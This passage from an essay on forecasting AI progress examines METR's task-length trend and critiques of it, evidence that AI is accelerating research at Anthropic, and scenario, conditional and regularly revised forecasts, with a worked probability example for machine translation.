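| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | About 630-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | About 16,000-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | About 1.5-million-fold |

The first row uses METR's earlier estimates for models from before 2023, which METR did not retest. In the other two rows, replacing some of the tasks was enough to make the trend steeper. The estimated task length fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5. Only five of the 31 longest tasks had measured human completion times, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

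ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. The task lengths were much less certain, and one kind of error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had recruited stronger people for harder tasks, which might also change the doubling time.

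*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that doublings in task length are not equal steps in difficulty. For AI systems, tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard as tasks that take 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's task length was under 4 minutes, so a trend line that starts in 2023 includes this easier range. Some of the line's steepness may come from that range, and later growth would not repeat it.

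Such a curve can't support a forecast anywhere near twenty years ahead. Even at 207 days per doubling, task length in 2046 would be more than 300 million years of full-time work, which is longer than any real task. METR's tests also don't include translation. They are more useful for evaluating the broader claim that nobody can forecast AI, where they support forecasts of a few years at most.

A benchmark trend can also overstate what AI can do in ordinary work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Despite this fast progress, the agents still had an even chance of success only on tasks shorter than four hours, far below the length METR's tests suggested. Naam, in *The Most Important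 Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from OpenAI's and Google's own data that extrapolating METR's curve greatly overstates the length of research task that AI can handle in practice, and that the gap is growing.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in an update published in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI systems kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that people have to judge. METR's staff asked models to design new tests of AI, and found none of the designs useful. Models also judged philosophical arguments worse than people did. Developers can train a system on millions of programming problems because a computer can mark the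 answers. A computer cannot mark the translation of a short story that way, so a trend in programming is a poor guide to literary translation.

### Why a trend may stop or steepen

A trend stops if what drives it runs out. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on training a model and triples the amount every year. After ten years it would be spending $59 trillion, about half of the world's annual output. Growth in spending has to slow long before that, and progress will slow with it unless researchers find ways to do more with the same money. Ratings can also reach their ceiling before progress slows. Once raters score a computer's news translations as highly as a professional's, further improvement hardly shows in the ratings, even if the system is still getting better at translating novels.

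A trend steepens if a new method arrives or if AI starts to speed up AI research. Four METR researchers spent eleven weeks looking for this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Rodriguez describes their findings in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, where "RSI" means recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Anthropic's test scores had been rising about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI.

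Most of the evidence for that 80% is not public. METR acknowledges in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but added that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

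The forecast depends heavily on whether the speed-up is a single step or keeps growing. If progress stays at twice its old rate, the next five years will bring ten years' worth of progress at the old rate. At the low and high ends of METR's range, they will bring 6.5 and 15 years' worth. But if the rate doubles again each year, to 4, 8, 16 and 32 times the old one, they will bring 62 years' worth. A forecaster looking only at the data for 2026 cannot tell these cases apart.

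Davidson breaks the question into three steps. Better AI does more research work, the extra work adds to total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. He thinks recent evidence makes the first step look much stronger than he had believed. The second is less certain because running experiments also takes computers, and extra AI researchers may have to wait for computers to become available. He still considers this bottleneck plausible at a later stage.

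### Ranges, scenarios and conditional forecasts

Careful forecasters include this uncertainty in the forecast. The simplest way is to give a range of dates that widens the further ahead they look, as RAND's panellists did in 1964. Another is to describe several futures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by Yoshua Bengio and others and backed by about thirty governments, considered it plausible that progress up to 2030 would slow down, continue at its recent pace or speed up sharply. A government can check whether its plans would work in each case. But one of the three is almost certain to happen, so nobody can judge the list's accuracy unless it includes probabilities.

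A detailed scenario is easier to check. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, makes many specific predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the measurable ones with events and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. A later preliminary count put it at about 75%. Readers could therefore see within a year that the scenario had predicted faster progress than occurred.

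The same group makes its later forecasts conditional. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that an AI able to replace a leading company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecast does not apply if governments or companies slow development. The condition is reasonable because predicting what governments will do is a separate problem, but omitting it misstates the group's claim.

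The group also published several calculations side by side. A model of how well AI chooses research projects gave the second half of 2027, and so did Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it had automated. Companies' own estimates of how much faster their staff worked gave mid-2028. A fuller model, adjusted to match METR's finding, gave February 2027. The results differ by more than a year depending on the method. Their rough agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the calculations draw on what Anthropic reported about itself or on METR's account of evidence that nobody else can see.

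For machine translation, the useful condition is whether a new method arrives. The chance that computers pass the 2046 short-story test is then

P(pass) = P(new method) × P(pass if there is one) + P(no new method) × P(pass if there is none)

Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster puts the chance of passing at 50% with refinements of existing methods and 80% with a new one. With a 54% chance of a new method, the overall chance of passing is 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.46 × 0.5, or 66%. The arrival formula gives a wide range for the chance of a new method, from 19% to 87%, but across that range the overall chance of passing varies only from 56% to 76%.

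If a forecaster gives existing methods only a 5% chance, however, the same extremes produce totals of 19% and 70%. Unforeseeable breakthroughs therefore make the forecast very uncertain only if existing methods are likely to fall short. Researchers can already learn something about how likely that is by testing current systems on whole stories and measuring how quickly they improve.

A conditional forecast needs resolution criteria for its condition as well as for the event. Dorren's "barring a scientific breakthrough" had none, so people can still argue about whether neural translation counts as one. A forecaster could name a panel in advance to decide whether a system used a new method. She should also publish one forecast that assumes a breakthrough and one that assumes none, so that one of them can be scored whatever happens.

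The other common practice is to revise forecasts on a schedule. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced a tentative plan to do so every quarter. There, Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, no longer wanted to rely on task length alone, because they did not know what length would be enough to replace programmers, or whether any would. They added calculations based on companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programming.

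Less than three months later, METR's report surprised the group, who took it to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the boldest in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. Unlikely events do sometimes happen, and METR's estimate could be too high, but the group concluded that its model had been wrong and published its guesses about why.

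Not everyone moved as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He also complained that many people were only now making changes that the evidence had justified months earlier.

If a forecaster gives a probability of 60% today and expects to give 70% next year, she already has a reason to give 70% now. She can expect to revise her forecast, but not in a direction she can predict. If good results in the next WMT contest would raise her 60% to 70%, and good and bad results are equally likely, then bad results should lower it to 50%. Because the contest is held every year, anyone with a forecast for 2046 can use it as a regular date to publish a new probability beside the old one and explain the change.
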